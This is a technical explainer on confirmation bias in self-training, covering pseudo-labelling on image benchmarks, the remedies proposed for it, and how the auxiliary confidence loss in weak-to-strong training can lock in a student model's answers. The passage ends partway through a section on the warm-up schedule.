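# Confirmation bias when a strong model is trained on its own confident mistakes

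## How a model comes to learn from its own mistakes

In machine learning, confirmation bias occurs when a model that trains on its own predictions reinforces its own mistakes. When a wrong prediction is used as a training label, training makes the model more confident in it, so the same error is more likely to become a label again in the next round. Much of the research concerns image classification, where engineers train on a model's predictions because labeling images by hand costs money. Confirmation bias also matters in weak-to-strong training, which studies how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One weak-to-strong method rewards a strong model for keeping its own answer when a weaker supervisor's label contradicts it.

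### Labels and loss

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. Say there are two classes, cat and dog, and a network gives some photograph 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat. To train the network, an engineer supplies a label, computes a number (the loss) that is large when the probabilities fit the label badly, and shifts the network's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy. With *y* for the label and *f* for the predicted probability of "dog", it has the form that Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, gives for a single output:

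L(y, f) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

If the label is "dog", *y* is 1, the second term is zero, and the loss is −log 0.7, about 0.36. If the label is "cat", *y* is 0 and the loss is −log 0.3, about 1.20.

A hard label is exactly 0 or 1. A soft label is a probability, or a list of probabilities when there are many classes. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (2023) makes the same distinction between a hard loss, which compares the prediction with one known class, and a soft loss, which uses the full set of predicted probabilities as the target.

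The difference matters a good deal when the label comes from the model itself. A network first computes a raw score, which can be any number, and then squashes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy pushes that score by an amount proportional to *y* − *f*, the label minus the prediction. If the label is a soft 0.7 and the prediction is 0.7, the push is zero. If someone rounds the label up to a hard 1, the push is 0.3 towards "dog", even though rounding adds no information about the photograph.

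### Self-training and pseudo-labels

Engineers usually train a model on its own output because labels are scarce and raw data is plentiful. Semi-supervised learning covers methods that use both labelled and unlabelled data, and self-training is one of the oldest of them. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the standard procedure in *Self-Training*. An engineer first trains a classifier on the small labelled set. The classifier then predicts classes for the unlabelled examples, and the predictions that pass a confidence threshold become pseudo-labels, which are treated as true in training. The engineer trains a new classifier on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples, and repeats the cycle until no unlabelled example is left or none passes the threshold.

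Training a classifier on its own confident predictions is expected to help if examples of one class lie close together and sparse regions separate the classes. The classifier then makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, so its confident predictions are mostly right, and training on them moves the boundary into the sparse regions. If the layout of the data has no such relation to the classes, there is no reason to expect unlabelled examples to help. The confidence threshold for accepting predictions is hard to set even when this assumption holds. A low threshold lets in many wrong labels, but a very high one, as Amini and colleagues point out, relies heavily on a confidence score that may be off because the classifier learned it from a small sample.

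In their version, a pseudo-labelled example leaves the unlabelled pool, so a wrong label is permanent. Lee's version assigns every unlabelled example its most probable class and recomputes that choice at each update of the network, so a label can change whenever the prediction does. But training on the label makes the prediction less likely to change.

Lee tested the method on handwritten digits. With 600 labelled images, adding pseudo-labels for the rest cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%. The average entropy of the predictions on test images, a measure of how undecided they are, fell from 0.0317 to 0.0114. The network became both more accurate and more confident, which is the goal of self-training. But the entropy is averaged over all test images, so it doesn't show how confident the network became on the 5% it still got wrong.

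### The feedback loop

Suppose the photograph is of a cat, the network rates "dog" as more likely, and training updates the raw score directly with a step size of 1.

1. *Predict.* The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.70.
2. *Harden.* The procedure rounds 0.70 up to 1, and "dog" becomes the label. The 0.30 for "cat" drops out.
3. *Train on the prediction.* Cross-entropy pushes the raw score towards "dog" by 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
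4. *Predict again.* The probability of "dog" is now 0.76, which rounds to the same label. Two more passes take it to 0.80 and then 0.83.

When the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.70, two training steps on the correct label, "cat", bring it below one half (to 0.54, then 0.40). At 0.83 the same correction takes three steps (0.68, 0.52, 0.39), and the longer the loop has run, the more steps it takes. Real networks are more complicated because all images share the same parameters, so a label on one cat also shifts the predictions for others.

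The calculation does not use the true label. If the photograph had shown a dog, the same rise from 0.70 to 0.83 would have been an improvement. Self-training can therefore help or harm through the same mechanism, and the outcome depends heavily on how many of the predictions are right when the loop starts.

Soft labels weaken the loop but do not eliminate it. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) used soft pseudo-labels in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, but had to add a loss term that concentrates each prediction on one class, because training could otherwise stall without clear guidance. That term pushes the soft labels partway toward hard ones, and in their experiments the plain version of the method still fitted its own errors.

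### Where the name comes from

In psychology, confirmation bias is people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour. Arazo and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a network's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, with growing confidence in the errors and growing resistance to change. The two are only partly similar. A biased person handles outside evidence one-sidedly, but a pseudo-label contains no outside evidence. The network also doesn't choose its pseudo-labels, because the training procedure turns its predictions into labels whatever they are. Finally, the psychological term covers true beliefs as well as false ones, while the machine-learning term covers only incorrect predictions.

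Arazo and colleagues cite two earlier works for the name "confirmation bias". The older is a 2017 paper by Tarvainen and Valpola on a method called Mean Teacher, though the term may have been used earlier. Tarvainen and Valpola were working with a network that supplies its own training targets. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) explains that if the loss from the network's own targets outweighs the loss from true labels, the network stops learning anything new and keeps predicting the same targets. Tarvainen and Valpola addressed this by taking the targets from a separate teacher network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's.

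Researchers had earlier called the problem "noise accumulation", a term Arazo and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper on emotion recognition. Others have written of snowball effects. "Confirmation bias" became the usual name, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses it in the same sense.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In the methods above, some true labels are always present to pull against the model's errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a setting where the student gets none. Their team at OpenAI wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check, and as a stand-in they had small language models supervise large ones. The experiment involves three models:

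- The *weak supervisor* is a small pretrained model that the researchers fine-tune on true labels. Its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels.
- The *strong student* is a larger pretrained model that they fine-tune on those weak labels.
- The *strong ceiling* is the same large model fine-tuned on true labels, which shows what the student could do with good supervision.

They score the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

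PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of test items correctly, the ceiling model 95% and the student 80%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 25, so its PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, 1 means it reaches the ceiling, and a negative PGR means it does worse than its supervisor.

A student can outperform the weak model that labels its training data. Burns and colleagues argue that this is possible because a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to apply it to. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. The danger is that the student will learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. If it fitted the weak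 labels perfectly, it would reproduce every error, and its performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.

To discourage imitation, they added an auxiliary confidence loss, a term that trains the student towards its own hardened prediction even where the weak label disagrees. This brings back the loop from self-training, since part of the training target is again the student's own output. The weak labels are also a less reliable check on the student than the true labels were on the image classifiers, because when a weak label contradicts the student, either may be wrong.

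### Four cases

On each item, the supervisor's weak label can be right or wrong, and so can the answer the student would give from its own beliefs. A wrong label is a supervisor error, and a wrong answer from the student's own beliefs is the student's own error, whether or not the label is also wrong. The table counts the four combinations over 1,000 items with two possible answers each, first for a student that has had time to learn the task and then for one judged too early. The numbers are made up for illustration.

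| Supervisor's label | Student's own answer | Student later in training | Student judged too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 600 | 500 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 150 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | 150 |
| **Items the supervisor gets right** | | **700** | **700** |
| **Items the student gets right** | | **800** | **650** |

For the later student, copying the supervisor gives 700 right answers and keeping the student's own gives 800, so a loss that favours the student looks like a success. With the 95% ceiling from before, its PGR is 0.4. But the gain of 100 is a net figure, because keeping the student's answers avoids 200 supervisor errors and also discards 100 right labels that would have corrected the student. Confirmation bias causes harm in this setting on those 100 items, where the training data contained the correction and the loss trained against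 it. Someone who knew the truth and could pick the better answer each time would get 900 right.

The overall score does not show any of this. Seeing it requires looking separately at the items the supervisor gets right and the items it gets wrong, as Burns and colleagues do when they measure agreement between student and supervisor.

On the 100 items that both models get wrong, the weak label matches the student's own prediction because there are only two possible answers. Both therefore train the student toward the wrong answer, and there is no disagreement to flag the item as doubtful.

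Whether to trust the student over the supervisor depends on how often the student is right when the two disagree. The later student disagrees with the supervisor on 300 items and is right on 200 of them. The student judged too early disagrees on 350 and is right on only 150. Keeping the early student's answers gives 650 correct labels, which is 50 fewer than copying the supervisor, and a PGR of −0.2. The supervisor is equally accurate in both columns, so the two results differ only because the student's answers became labels at different times. In this example, using them too early gives 150 fewer correct labels than using the later student's answers.

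*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) observes that pseudo-labels are usually least accurate early in training, and suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong ones may happen then. The paper studies semi-supervised training with very few labels. A large pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge, so its early answers might be much better than those assumed in the second column, though probably not on every task.

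## Image classifiers trained on their own labels

Image classification is well suited to measuring confirmation bias because researchers can hide the true labels of most images, let the network supply its own, and then count the errors. Lee's 2013 results did not show how confident a network becomes in its wrong answers. Arazo and colleagues measured that confidence directly and tested which changes to training reduce it.

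### Plain pseudo-labelling

Their main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has 100 classes. They kept the true labels of 500 or 4,000 training images and hid the rest. The network trained on only the labelled images for 10 epochs (passes through the data), and its predictions for the other images became the first soft pseudo-labels. It then trained on all the images, and its latest predictions replaced the pseudo-labels at the end of each epoch. Training ran for 400 epochs.

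One loss term in the procedure concentrates each prediction on one class. Another term penalises the network for putting most images into the same class, because early on, when most predictions are wrong, the network can lower its loss that way without learning anything useful.

A toy problem called "two moons" illustrates the failure. The data are 1,000 points forming two interlocking crescents, with four true labels per crescent, and the classifier should find the curved gap between them. Plain pseudo-labelling produced a straight boundary, which cannot follow the gap. Presumably, the classifier first fit a line to the eight true labels, the line gave wrong pseudo-labels to the tips of the crescents, and training on those pseudo-labels reinforced the line.

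Arazo and colleagues measured the network's confidence in its mistakes by averaging, over the images it misclassified, the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and its prediction. For ten classes, the measure is 2.30 when the prediction is spread evenly, and it grows as the prediction concentrates. A wrong prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others scores about 4.15. Under plain pseudo-labelling, the measure rose sharply during training, so the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes.

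### Mixup and a minimum of true labels

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples. It draws a random number δ between 0 and 1 and combines both the images and their labels:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂

y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

Suppose one image has a pseudo-label of 0.9 for "dog", the other has the label "cat", and δ is 0.6. The blend's target for "dog" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54. If the network predicts 0.9 for "dog" on the blend, cross-entropy pushes the raw "dog" score down by 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36. Over many blends, the network learns to change its prediction gradually between examples, and its predictions on unblended images also become less extreme. The procedure computes the next pseudo-labels from unblended images, so those labels are less confident too.

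Mixup lowers a model's confidence in both right and wrong answers because it has no information about which labels are wrong. This makes errors easier to reverse, but mixup does not reverse them on its own.

The other remedy supplies that pressure. With 500 true labels among 45,000 training images (the researchers held 5,000 out for validation) and batches of 100, an average batch contains about one truly labelled image. The total loss is

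ℓ = N_l ℓ̄_l + N_u ℓ̄_u

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled images and the barred terms are the average losses on each. At 500 labels, N_u is 89 times N_l, so fitting the pseudo-labels counts for far more than fitting the true ones. Arazo and colleagues required at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch, which cuts the ratio to about 5 to 1. The true labels belong to other photographs and can't correct a wrong pseudo-label directly. But every update to the shared parameters now includes a substantial pull towards features that give right answers.

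The table shows their validation error rates, in per cent.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 true labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 true labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 | 48.54 |
| With at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 | 46.60 |
| With mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 | 41.80 |
| With both | 13.68 | 6.90 | 38.78 |

With 500 labels, requiring a minimum number of truly labelled images per batch reduces error by 17.4 percentage points, mixup alone reduces it by 20.3, and the two together reduce it by 38.8. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the minimum adds little, probably because an average batch already contains about nine truly labelled images. With 500 labels, raising the minimum to 64 per batch increased the error to 19.40%, perhaps because the network trained on the same few images so often that it memorised them.

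Networks trained only on the true labels had test errors of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labelling, which also used the unlabelled images, had errors of 52.44% with 500 labels and 11.40% with 4,000, so it did worse with 500 labels but much better with 4,000. The comparison is rough because the pseudo-labelling errors were measured on validation images instead of test images, and the label-only networks had extra data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Still, one would expect this reversal from the feedback loop.

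The term that sharpens predictions could also raise the error when labels were scarce. With both remedies in place and 500 labels, raising its weight from 0.4 to 2 increased the error from 13.68% to 25.92%. When the researchers also cut the weight of the term against single-class predictions from 0.8 to 0.1, the error reached 83.96%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. Too little sharpening also increased the error, to 23.50% at a weight of 0.1.

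These remedies did not work as well on other networks. A different architecture trained with the same 500 labels and both remedies had an error of 29.50%. Arazo and colleagues attributed this to the network fitting incorrect pseudo-labels while failing to learn the true labels properly. Mild dropout (randomly switching off units in training) and stronger data augmentation reduced the error to 10.94%. On the original network, the full method reached a test error of 8.80%.

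### The first epochs

If the early predictions decide whether the loop helps, improving labels at the start should do more good than improving them later. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, tested this on the two moons dataset with FlexMatch, a method that trains on predictions above a confidence threshold and adjusts the threshold for each class. They gave it 2, 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class and measured the accuracy of the pseudo-labels once training had converged. Accuracy was almost the same with 5, 10 and 20 labels per class, but clearly lower with 2. One would expect such a sudden drop from a loop that either corrects itself or doesn't. After about 25 of the 200 training iterations, the network made only slight further corrections to its wrong pseudo-labels.

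The researchers then added pseudo-labels from outside the network. A clustering algorithm grouped the points by position, and each group was given the label of a truly labelled point inside it. For five epochs the network trained on the sum of these pseudo-labels and its own predictions, then went back to its own predictions alone. They tried this at the start of training and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The earlier the five epochs came, the more they improved test accuracy, averaged over 20 runs.

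Results on photographs were similar but noisier. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch reached 94.86% accuracy with 40 true labels but only 59.06% with 10, one per class. In a separate comparison with 10 labels, outside pseudo-labels in the early phase raised average accuracy from 58.17% to 68.01%. Each average covers three runs, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points, so the gain could easily be luck. When the researchers chose the 10 images to label rather than picking them at random, the runs varied much less, and the outside pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 76.65% to 82.95%.

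The outside labels were often wrong. About 52% were correct when they were built from randomly chosen images, and about 71% when the images were deliberately chosen. But they came from features that a network had learned without any labels, so they didn't repeat the classifier's own early guesses. Keeping them late in training held accuracy back. The best time to drop them was before epoch 60 with 40 true labels, and after epoch 120 with 10.

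Starting from a pretrained network is another way to get good early labels. In *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained FixMatch, which uses a fixed confidence threshold, from scratch on photographs of birds. They kept 15% of the images labelled and increased the number of species from 10 to 200. Pseudo-label accuracy and test accuracy both fell as the number of species grew. They argue that a pretrained network guards against this because its features already separate many of the classes.

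A simpler precaution is a warm-up, in which the weight on the loss from the network's own pseudo-labels starts at zero and rises gradually. Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, object that a warm-up gives right and wrong pseudo-labels the same weight at any given moment. A fixed confidence threshold does distinguish between them, but early in training almost no predictions pass it, so the network learns from the few true labels alone and overfits them. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, between roughly epochs 20 and 40, the loss on the labelled images fell while the loss on test images rose. When more predictions later pass the threshold, they come from a network that has already overfitted.

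Their alternative weights each pseudo-label by its estimated chance of being right. After each epoch, it fits two overlapping curves to the network's confidence scores, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. It doesn't use the true answers to tell them apart, but assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the right labels. Adding this method to FixMatch on CIFAR-10 cut the error from 13.81% to 7.46% with 40 true labels, but only from 5.07% to 5.01% with 250. The assumption suits these datasets, but it would fail on a group of errors that the network makes as confidently as it gives right answers.

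### Separating the labeller from the learner

All of these methods leave one network writing the labels and learning from them. In Mean Teacher, the method mentioned earlier that takes its targets from a running average of the student, there are formally two networks. At each step the teacher's parameters move a little towards the student's:

teacher ← m × teacher + (1 − m) × student

With *m* at 0.99, the teacher's original parameters account for 37% of the average after 100 steps and 5% after 300. If the student settles on an error, the teacher picks it up within a few hundred steps and then gives it back to the student as a target. If a true label later pulls the student away from the error, the teacher lags behind and pulls it back. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS*, argue that this coupling lets errors accumulate and can make a misclassification irreversible. Averaging the student's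 past parameters smooths out brief fluctuations but adds no evidence that the student didn't already have. Mean Teacher still helped in practice. Arazo and colleagues list its test error on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels as 27.45%, against 43.64% for training on the labels alone.

Yao and colleagues instead trained two networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. Each network learned from its own pseudo-labels and from the other's confident pseudo-labels. If one network makes an error because of its random start, the other may not share it, and the other's label then counteracts the error. They measured the distance between parameters and found that a running average of a network's parameters stayed close to that network, while the two separately started networks stayed well apart. They did not track which individual errors were later corrected.

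Exchanging pseudo-labels between the networks improved accuracy modestly over an otherwise identical method. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, accuracy rose from 90.24% to 91.82%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across runs. The gain on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels was more convincing, from 53.42% to 55.91%. The networks' pseudo-labels also grew more alike during training, which left less disagreement to learn from. If both networks start with the same error, exchanging labels only confirms it.

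Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, gave the teacher information from outside the loop. Their training alternates between two steps:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student takes one training step on those labels.
2. The procedure measures the updated student's loss on truly labelled images, then adjusts the teacher in the direction that would have made this loss lower.

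In symbols, the teacher minimises

L_l(θ_S − η∇L_u(θ_T, θ_S))

Here θ_S and θ_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, L_u is the student's loss on the pseudo-labels, η is the step size, and L_l is the loss on true labels. The expression inside the outer brackets gives the student's parameters after its step. If a set of pseudo-labels makes the student worse on images with true labels, the teacher becomes less likely to produce such pseudo-labels again. An ordinary fixed teacher gets no such feedback, even when its labels harm the student.

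Pham and colleagues tried this on a version of two moons with 2,000 points and six true labels. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and misclassified half the data, including some of the six labelled points. The teacher with feedback separated the crescents, and did so much more reliably over repeated runs. With 10% of the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method reached 73.89% accuracy, compared with 68.07% for the semi-supervised method they also used to train the teacher.

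### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and most used small networks trained from scratch. Recent papers use stronger models but describe much the same problem. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) notes that a very strict threshold may mostly select easy examples, which add little. *CoVar* (2026) criticises judging a prediction by its highest probability alone. Two predictions can both give their top class a probability of 0.6, while one puts the remaining 0.4 on a single class and the other spreads it over many. A threshold treats them identically, so *CoVar* also accounts for how the remaining probability is distributed.

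*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* is about the images that a threshold discards, many of which lie near the boundary between classes. Its method trains an extra network to pick useful discarded images and correct their pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100 with 100 labels, this cut the error of one recent method from 38.08% to 34.94%. Reusing the selected images with their original pseudo-labels gave worse results than leaving them out. The paper also reports that learning to correct pseudo-labels in the style of Meta Pseudo Labels, without selecting images, did not improve a learner that already adapted its thresholds and could make it worse.

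Other work changes the training loop. *SemiOccam* (2025) computes pseudo-labels once, after the first stage of training has converged, so errors have fewer rounds to build up. *DualFete* (2025), a paper on outlining structures in medical scans, divides remedies into those that lower confidence and those that actively steer the model, and proposes feedback between teacher and student as a form of steering.

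Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) report the result closest to a large language model's situation in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. Starting from large pretrained vision models, they compared four semi-supervised methods with fine-tuning on the few labelled images alone, across 12 settings. On average, full fine-tuning on the labelled images matched or beat the semi-supervised methods. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage the model's original general abilities when they can change every parameter. Pretraining may therefore protect a model by improving its first guesses, as Wang and colleagues argue, but also give it more general ability to lose when it trains on wrong guesses.

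One method fine-tunes several pretrained models in different ways, combines their labels for the images, and trains a single model on them. It beat existing methods on most of the tasks tested. Like cross-labelling, it depends on the models making different mistakes.

### Which remedies need true labels

Unlike a weak-to-strong student, which has no true labels, the image classifiers had a few. The table shows what each remedy requires and what might happen if weak labels replaced the true ones. The last column is inference, since none of these image experiments tested that replacement.

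| Remedy | Does the remedy itself use true labels? | With weak labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | No | Lowers confidence as before, in supervisor errors too |
| Minimum of labelled examples per batch | Yes, in every batch | Repeats the supervisor's errors along with its right answers |
| Outside pseudo-labels in the early phase | A few, to name the clusters | The weak labels could serve as the outside labels |
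| Warm-up or confidence threshold | No | Usable, but the student may first overfit the weak labels |
| Running average of the student | No | Usable, with the same risk of copying the student's errors |
| Cross-labelling or several labellers | Only to train the labellers | Needs further strong models with different errors |
| Meta Pseudo Labels | Yes, to score the student | Rewards labels that make the student agree with its supervisor |
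| Learned correction of discarded labels | Yes, along with confident pseudo-labels | Learns to correct towards the supervisor's answers |

Even the remedies marked "no" involved true labels at some stage of training. Mixup lowered the error at 500 labels from 52.44% to 32.10% with about one true label in each batch, but these experiments don't show what it would have done with none.

The early outside labels are the most encouraging case for weak-to-strong training, because they may have helped even though almost half of them were wrong. A weak supervisor is often more accurate than that. However, Wen and colleagues could check test accuracy to find out when the outside labels had begun to hold the student back, which a weak-to-strong experimenter cannot do without true answers.

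## When the confidence loss locks in a wrong answer

In weak-to-strong training, the auxiliary confidence loss shifts weight from the weak labels to the student's own predictions. Once those predictions carry enough weight, an item's weak label can no longer change the student's answer, even when the label is right.

### Two forms of the same loss

Burns and colleagues turned their language tasks into yes-or-no questions. The model might see a science question with one candidate answer, for example, and give a probability that the answer is correct. Write *f* for the student's probability of "yes" and *w* for the weak supervisor's. The student's hardened prediction, *h*, is 1 if *f* is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

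L = (1 − α) CE(f, w) + α CE(f, h)

where CE(f, y) is the cross-entropy of the prediction *f* against the label *y*. The first term trains the student towards the weak label, and the second trains it towards its own hardened answer. The mixing weight α sets the balance. At α = 0 this is ordinary training on weak labels, and at α = 1 it is pure self-training.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so a weighted average of two cross-entropies equals one cross-entropy against the averaged label:

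L = CE(f, (1 − α)w + αh)

The second form makes the effect on a single item easier to see. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the student's hardened answer is "no", and α is 0.5. The second form combines the first form's separate pushes towards "yes" and "no" into a single label of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, which is slightly closer to "no".

Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also adjusted the threshold for each batch of 32 items so that exactly 16 had a hardened prediction of 1. Half was a sensible share because they had roughly balanced the two classes in every dataset. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the share from the weak labels. Adjusting the threshold had little effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped significantly in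 a few cases.

### Where the mixed target comes from

Mixing a given label with the model's own prediction predates weak-to-strong training. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* for image datasets with wrong or missing labels. They reasoned that a wrong label will eventually conflict with what the network has learned from similar images, so the network's prediction deserves more trust as it improves. They warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent".

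Reed and colleagues tried a soft version, which mixes in the predicted probabilities, and a hard version, which mixes in only the most probable class. For an object detector that makes many yes-or-no predictions, the hard version uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. Apart from the threshold, the hard version's mixed target is the same as the one Burns and colleagues used. Reed and colleagues write β for the weight on the given label, which equals 1 − α. On handwritten digits, the best α was 0.2 for the hard version and 0.05 for the soft one. The hard version worked better in most of their tests. On recognising emotions in photographs of faces, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, while the soft version reached 85.6%.

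For the digits and faces, Reed and colleagues started from a network they had already trained on the given labels alone. Like a warm-up, this let the network learn something about the task before its predictions entered the target. They found that starting this way also let them put more weight on the given labels. They suggested changing the weight during training as future work.

An α of 0.2 gives the network's prediction too little weight to override a hard label. If the label is "cat" and the network predicts "dog", the target is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". Training still favours the label even when it is wrong, though less strongly than it would without the mixing. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues made this objection to fixed weights in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) and proposed a different weight for each image.

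Their method relies on networks' tendency to fit correct labels before random ones. An image with a wrong label therefore tends to have a high loss early in training. After each epoch, the method fits two curves to the losses, much as Zhu and colleagues later did with confidence scores, and estimates the probability that each label is wrong. That probability becomes α for that image. An image with a high loss might get an α of 0.9, so its target comes almost entirely from the network, while an image with a low loss has a target close to its given label.

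The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, in per cent. The researchers replaced some training labels with random ones, which could match the true label by chance. At 80% replacement, about 72% of all training labels were wrong.

| Share of labels replaced | Given labels only | Fixed α of 0.2 | Separate α for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7 | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
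| 50% | 55.9 | 56.4 | 65.0 |
| 80% | 25.3 | 25.7 | 64.2 |

The fixed weight made almost no difference, as expected if the given labels still dominate every target. The separate weights helped greatly when most labels were wrong but hurt slightly when all of them were right.

However, a high loss only shows that the network and the label disagree. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9 whether the label is wrong or the network is. The method can tell these cases apart only because correct labels are usually easier to learn, and that difference shrinks when the wrong labels also follow a pattern. On Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs with many confusions between similar classes, Arazo and colleagues found that a pretrained network easily fitted the wrong labels within one epoch of fine-tuning, which limited the method's ability to identify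 them. Weak-to-strong training similarly involves a pretrained student, brief fine-tuning, and supervisor errors that depend on the content of each item.

### The locking condition

Burns and colleagues used larger values of α than Reed and colleagues, and their weak labels were probabilities instead of hard labels. Both choices make it harder for the weak label to correct the student. The following calculation applies the formula to a single item to show how large α can be before correction becomes impossible. Burns and colleagues do not report this result.

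Suppose the true answer is "yes". The weak label gives "yes" a probability of *w*, which is above 0.5, and the student gives it a probability below 0.5. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the hardened prediction is 0, and the target is

(1 − α)w + α × 0 = (1 − α)w

Since the push on the raw score is proportional to the target minus the prediction, the student's probability moves towards (1 − α)w and stops there. It can rise past 0.5 only if (1 − α)w is greater than 0.5, or

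α < 1 − 0.5/w

For *w* = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.444. Even for a completely certain weak label (*w* = 1), the limit is only 0.5. So when α is 0.5 or more, no weak label can move the student across the threshold by itself, and the wrong answer is locked in.

Suppose the student starts with a 0.30 probability of "yes", the weak label is 0.9, and training updates the raw score directly with a step size of 1. Without the confidence loss, the probability rises to 0.44 and then 0.55, so two steps correct the mistake. With α at 0.25, the target is 0.675 and correction takes three steps (0.38, 0.45, 0.51). With α at 0.5, the target is 0.45, so the probability rises to 0.33, 0.36 and 0.38 in the first three steps but never exceeds 0.45.

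The table gives the target for several mixing weights. When the student's answer is "yes", its hardened prediction is 1, so the target is (1 − α)w + α.

| Mixing weight α | Target when w = 0.9 and the student's answer is "no" | Target when w = 0.9 and the student's answer is "yes" | Target when w = 0.7 and the student's answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
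| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.975 | 0.175 |

At α = 0.4 and *w* = 0.9, training pulls a student that starts on "no" past the 0.5 threshold and up to 0.94, so its starting answer doesn't matter. With the same weak label at α = 0.75, the student ends at 0.225 if it is below the threshold when α reaches that value, or at 0.975 if it is above.

Locking in a wrong answer does not always make the student more confident in it. At α = 0.75 and *w* = 0.9, the probability that the student gives "yes" moves to 0.225. A student that starts at 0.40 therefore becomes surer of its mistake, while one that starts at 0.05 becomes less sure. In pure self-training, both probabilities would keep falling towards zero.

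### Right answers lock in the same way

Suppose instead that the true answer is "no", the supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the student correctly gives it 0.3. The target is still (1 − α) × 0.9, and the limit on α is still 0.444. Above that limit, the loss protects the student from the supervisor's error. The formula contains only *f*, *w* and α, which are identical in the two cases, so the loss trains the student the same way whether the student or the supervisor is right.

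Values of α below 0.5 do allow some selection, because the supervisor's confidence still matters. Rearranging the condition shows that a weak label can correct the student if

w > 0.5/(1 − α)

At α = 0.2, any supervisor label above 0.625 can overturn the student's answer. At α = 0.4, the label has to be above 0.833, so the supervisor's more confident labels can still change the answer but hesitant ones can't. At α = 0.5 and above, no label can overturn the student's answer.

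Whether the supervisor's confidence is worth using depends on how well it tracks accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that labels with a confidence of 0.9 were right about 90% of the time. Suppose that holds, the student is right on 80% of items, and the two models make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the supervisor is right is

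0.2w / (0.2w + 0.8(1 − w))

This gives 69% for *w* = 0.9 and 37% for *w* = 0.7. The break-even point is *w* = 0.8, the student's accuracy, and an α of 0.375 would put the cut-off there. An α of 0.5 would keep the student's answer even against labels of 0.9, although those labels would be right in 69% of the disagreements.

This doesn't show that 0.5 is a bad setting. Real models often fail on the same items, so their errors aren't independent, and the student's accuracy varies from item to item. Raising α also makes the student imitate supervisor errors less across the whole dataset, which might outweigh the corrections it blocks. On most of the language tasks, the loss improved the accuracy of large students with much weaker supervisors.

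### How long a weak label can correct the student

Since α starts at zero, weak labels can correct the student early in training even if the final weight is well above the limit. With a warm-up over the first 20% of training, α after a fraction *s* of training is

α = α_max × s/0.2

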